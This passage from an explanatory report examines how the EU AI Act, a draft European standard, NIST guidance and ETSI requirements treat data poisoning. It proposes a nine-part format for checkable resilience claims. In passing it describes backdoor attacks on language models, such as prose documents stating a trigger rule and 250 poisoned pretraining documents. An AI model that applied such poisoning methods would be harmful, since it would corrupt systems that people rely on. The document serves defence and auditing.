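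The proof also does not directly cover Hu and colleagues' most successful poison, which consists of documents that state the trigger rule in prose instead of giving labelled examples. A defender might find such a rule by reading the training data, but would have to find the relevant documents among 100 billion tokens of web text.

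## What do laws and standards ask for, and what would a complete claim say?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist data poisoning. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. US guidance and a European security standard also address poisoning. None of these texts defines resilience precisely enough to determine whether a particular system is resilient.

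### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses in the system. Providers must include, "where appropriate", "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attempts to manipulate the training data, and the article names data poisoning. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks.

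This wording names a kind of attack but sets no budget. It also leaves unclear whether an employee who poisons the data counts as an unauthorised third party.

Under the article, providers must state a system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions for use, but they need not state how much poisoning the system withstands. The paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness does not mention cybersecurity, the heading under which poisoning falls. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models.

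Providers do not have to comply yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

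### The draft European standard

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the European Commission then checks whether they reflect the law. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it get a "presumption of conformity", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Authorities then assume that these providers meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

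The first standard supporting the Act covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July (DIN, 2026).

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on a draft if the response to it is positive, and deal with any comments in the next version. If an expert objected that a draft sets no poisoning budget, the objection might therefore not be addressed until that next version.

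The draft defines data poisoning more broadly than this report has so far. Its definition includes tampering with data that a finished system looks up while in use, such as documents a chatbot retrieves to answer a question. No attack class T(D) covers such tampering, because T(D) contains only changes to the training set.

The draft says that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Providers may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify this in their documentation. The clauses on poisoning tests, acceptance criteria and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge would be natural places to specify a budget and a tolerance.

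### Guidance from NIST

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy cited earlier, classifies attackers by what they control, such as training data, labels or source code, and by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Developers can describe an attack class in these terms, but they have to choose the budget themselves. The guidance is voluntary and deliberately recommends no acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

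Vassilev and colleagues caution that the evidence for most defences is experimental and that new attacks may break them. Data cleaning works better when poison makes up a large share of the training set than when the attack is stealthy. Most backdoor defences were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern, and some failed when researchers tried them on malware detectors.

A more basic obstacle is that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor looks the same as a natural feature of the data. In the earlier yellow-sticker example, no one can tell from the data alone whether the sticker is a trigger or parrots in this collection really do tend to have stickers next to them.

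Vassilev and colleagues add that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable", because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They recommend that anyone who proposes a defence also try to break it. Testing can make an attack too difficult for many attackers, but where the stakes are high, organisations may need other protection as well, such as treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its outputs can do.

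### ETSI's security requirements

ETSI, another European standards body, gives companies more detailed guidance in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", a term that includes data poisoning, but it does not define "withstand". Operators choose their protective measures based on costs and their own "corporate risk tolerance", so two companies can accept very different amounts of damage and both comply.

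The requirements for handling data are more concrete. Developers must check and clean the data, and must do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback. They must also document where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover poison only after training, if at all. The record should include the web address and the time of collection.

Such a record can help a developer apply a certificate later. Suppose the developer learns that an attacker controlled a certain website in March. A certificate for 20 added documents covers the attack if the record shows that 12 training documents came from that site in March, but not if it shows 3,000.

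ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into a training set, while Vassilev and colleagues describe it as inserting or modifying examples. Read literally, neither definition covers an attacker who only removes examples, even though removing six emails was enough to get the toll scam past the simple filter described earlier.

The Act, the NIST taxonomy and the ETSI standard all mention data poisoning, but none of them sets a budget, a baseline or a tolerance. A law that covers both hiring software and medical devices could hardly set one number for both. But unless suppliers state their own numbers, a company that has tested its product against only one weak attack can call it resilient, and so can a company that has proved a limit on the damage.

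### The parts of a complete claim

A claim that others can check has nine parts:

1. Learner and seed: the whole training procedure, including data cleaning and any pretrained model it starts from. The claim should give the random seed or state that it holds for every seed.
2. Operations and budget: what the attacker may do to the training data, how much of it they may change, and how to count the changes.
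3. Attacker's knowledge: whether the attacker knows the data, the defence, the seed and the test inputs, and whether they can react during training.
4. Baseline: the model or rule with which to compare the poisoned model.
5. Measure: the loss, and whether one attack must work against all test inputs or the attacker may prepare a separate one for each.
6. Tolerance: the largest degradation the claim allows, together with the loss on clean data.
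7. Probability: how often the claim may fail, and whether this depends on the seed, the training data or the choice of test inputs.
8. Proof or test: either a limit for every attack in the class, or a list of the attacks tried and how long each search ran.
9. Assumptions not checked: anything the claim relies on that nobody has verified, often including the budget itself.

### Two known results, part by part

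The table applies this list to the limit that Steinhardt and colleagues calculated in 2017 for handwritten ones and sevens, and to Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment with 250 poisoned documents.

| Part | 2017 certificate | 250-document experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Learner and seed | Outlier filter with the true class centres, then a linear classifier; any seed | Pretraining of models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters; three seeds |
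| Operations and budget | Adding up to 3,902 examples to 13,007 clean ones | Adding 250 documents, all of one type |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything | Open |
| Baseline | None | The same poisoned model without the trigger |
| Measure | Average hinge loss, which is never below the error rate | Rise in the perplexity of the model's text |
| Tolerance | 7% | A rise of 50 means visibly broken text; the measured rise was over 200 |
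| Probability | Open | Open |
| Proof or test | Proof, with approximations | Test of one kind of attack |
| Assumptions not checked | Training and test loss agree; the filter discards little that matters; a defender can know the true centres | The documents get into a real training set; the backdoor survives later training |

The missing baseline in the 2017 result matters little. The error without an attack cannot be below zero, so a 7% limit on the error under attack also limits the degradation to 7 percentage points. If the error without an attack is 2%, the limit on the degradation falls to 5 points.

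The missing probability matters more. To supply it, someone would have to state the classifier's largest possible score and add the corresponding allowance for the difference between training and test loss. The most doubtful assumption is that a defender knows the true centres.

The 250-document experiment compares the same model with and without the trigger, which isolates the effect of the backdoor. This does not measure whether the poison also made the model worse at ordinary text. Measuring that would require comparing it with a clean model.

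Testing with three seeds also gives little evidence of how reliably an attack works. An attack that succeeds in only 37% of training runs has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three.

The certificate is stronger because it holds even against an attacker who knows everything. But the experiment refutes claims of resilience, and a refutation is stronger when the attacker knows less, so it would help to state how little knowledge this attack needs.

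### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of disease in eye scans and advertises it as "robust to poisoning". Nobody could refute this, because the company can answer any successful attack by saying that it meant a different kind. If the software uses partition voting, the company could instead write:

> We divide our 100,000 training scans into 200 parts with a fixed hash function. We train one network from scratch on each part, using the published settings and random seeds, and take a majority vote. On our 10,000 test scans, the vote is wrong 4% of the time. If someone who knows all of this adds or removes up to 20 training scans, counting a replacement as two changes, the vote will be wrong on at most 7% of the test scans. This holds even if they prepare a separate attack for each test scan. For new scans from the same clinics, the limit is 7.5%,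 with 95% confidence. We proved the 7% limit by counting votes. We have not checked that our training scans are free of poison now, that outsiders can change at most 20 of them, or that the doctors labelled every test scan correctly.

The baseline here is the model trained on the company's current data, so the claim allows a degradation of at most 3 percentage points on the test scans. An auditor with access to the data can repeat the training and count the votes. A critic can refute the claim by finding 20 changes that make the vote wrong on more than 700 test scans.

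If 1,000 of the test scans show disease, the 7% limit would allow an attacker to hide 700 of them, or 70%, so the hospital should ask for a separate limit for diseased eyes. It should also ask how many training scans came from each clinic, because 500 scans from one dishonest clinic would be 25 times the budget.
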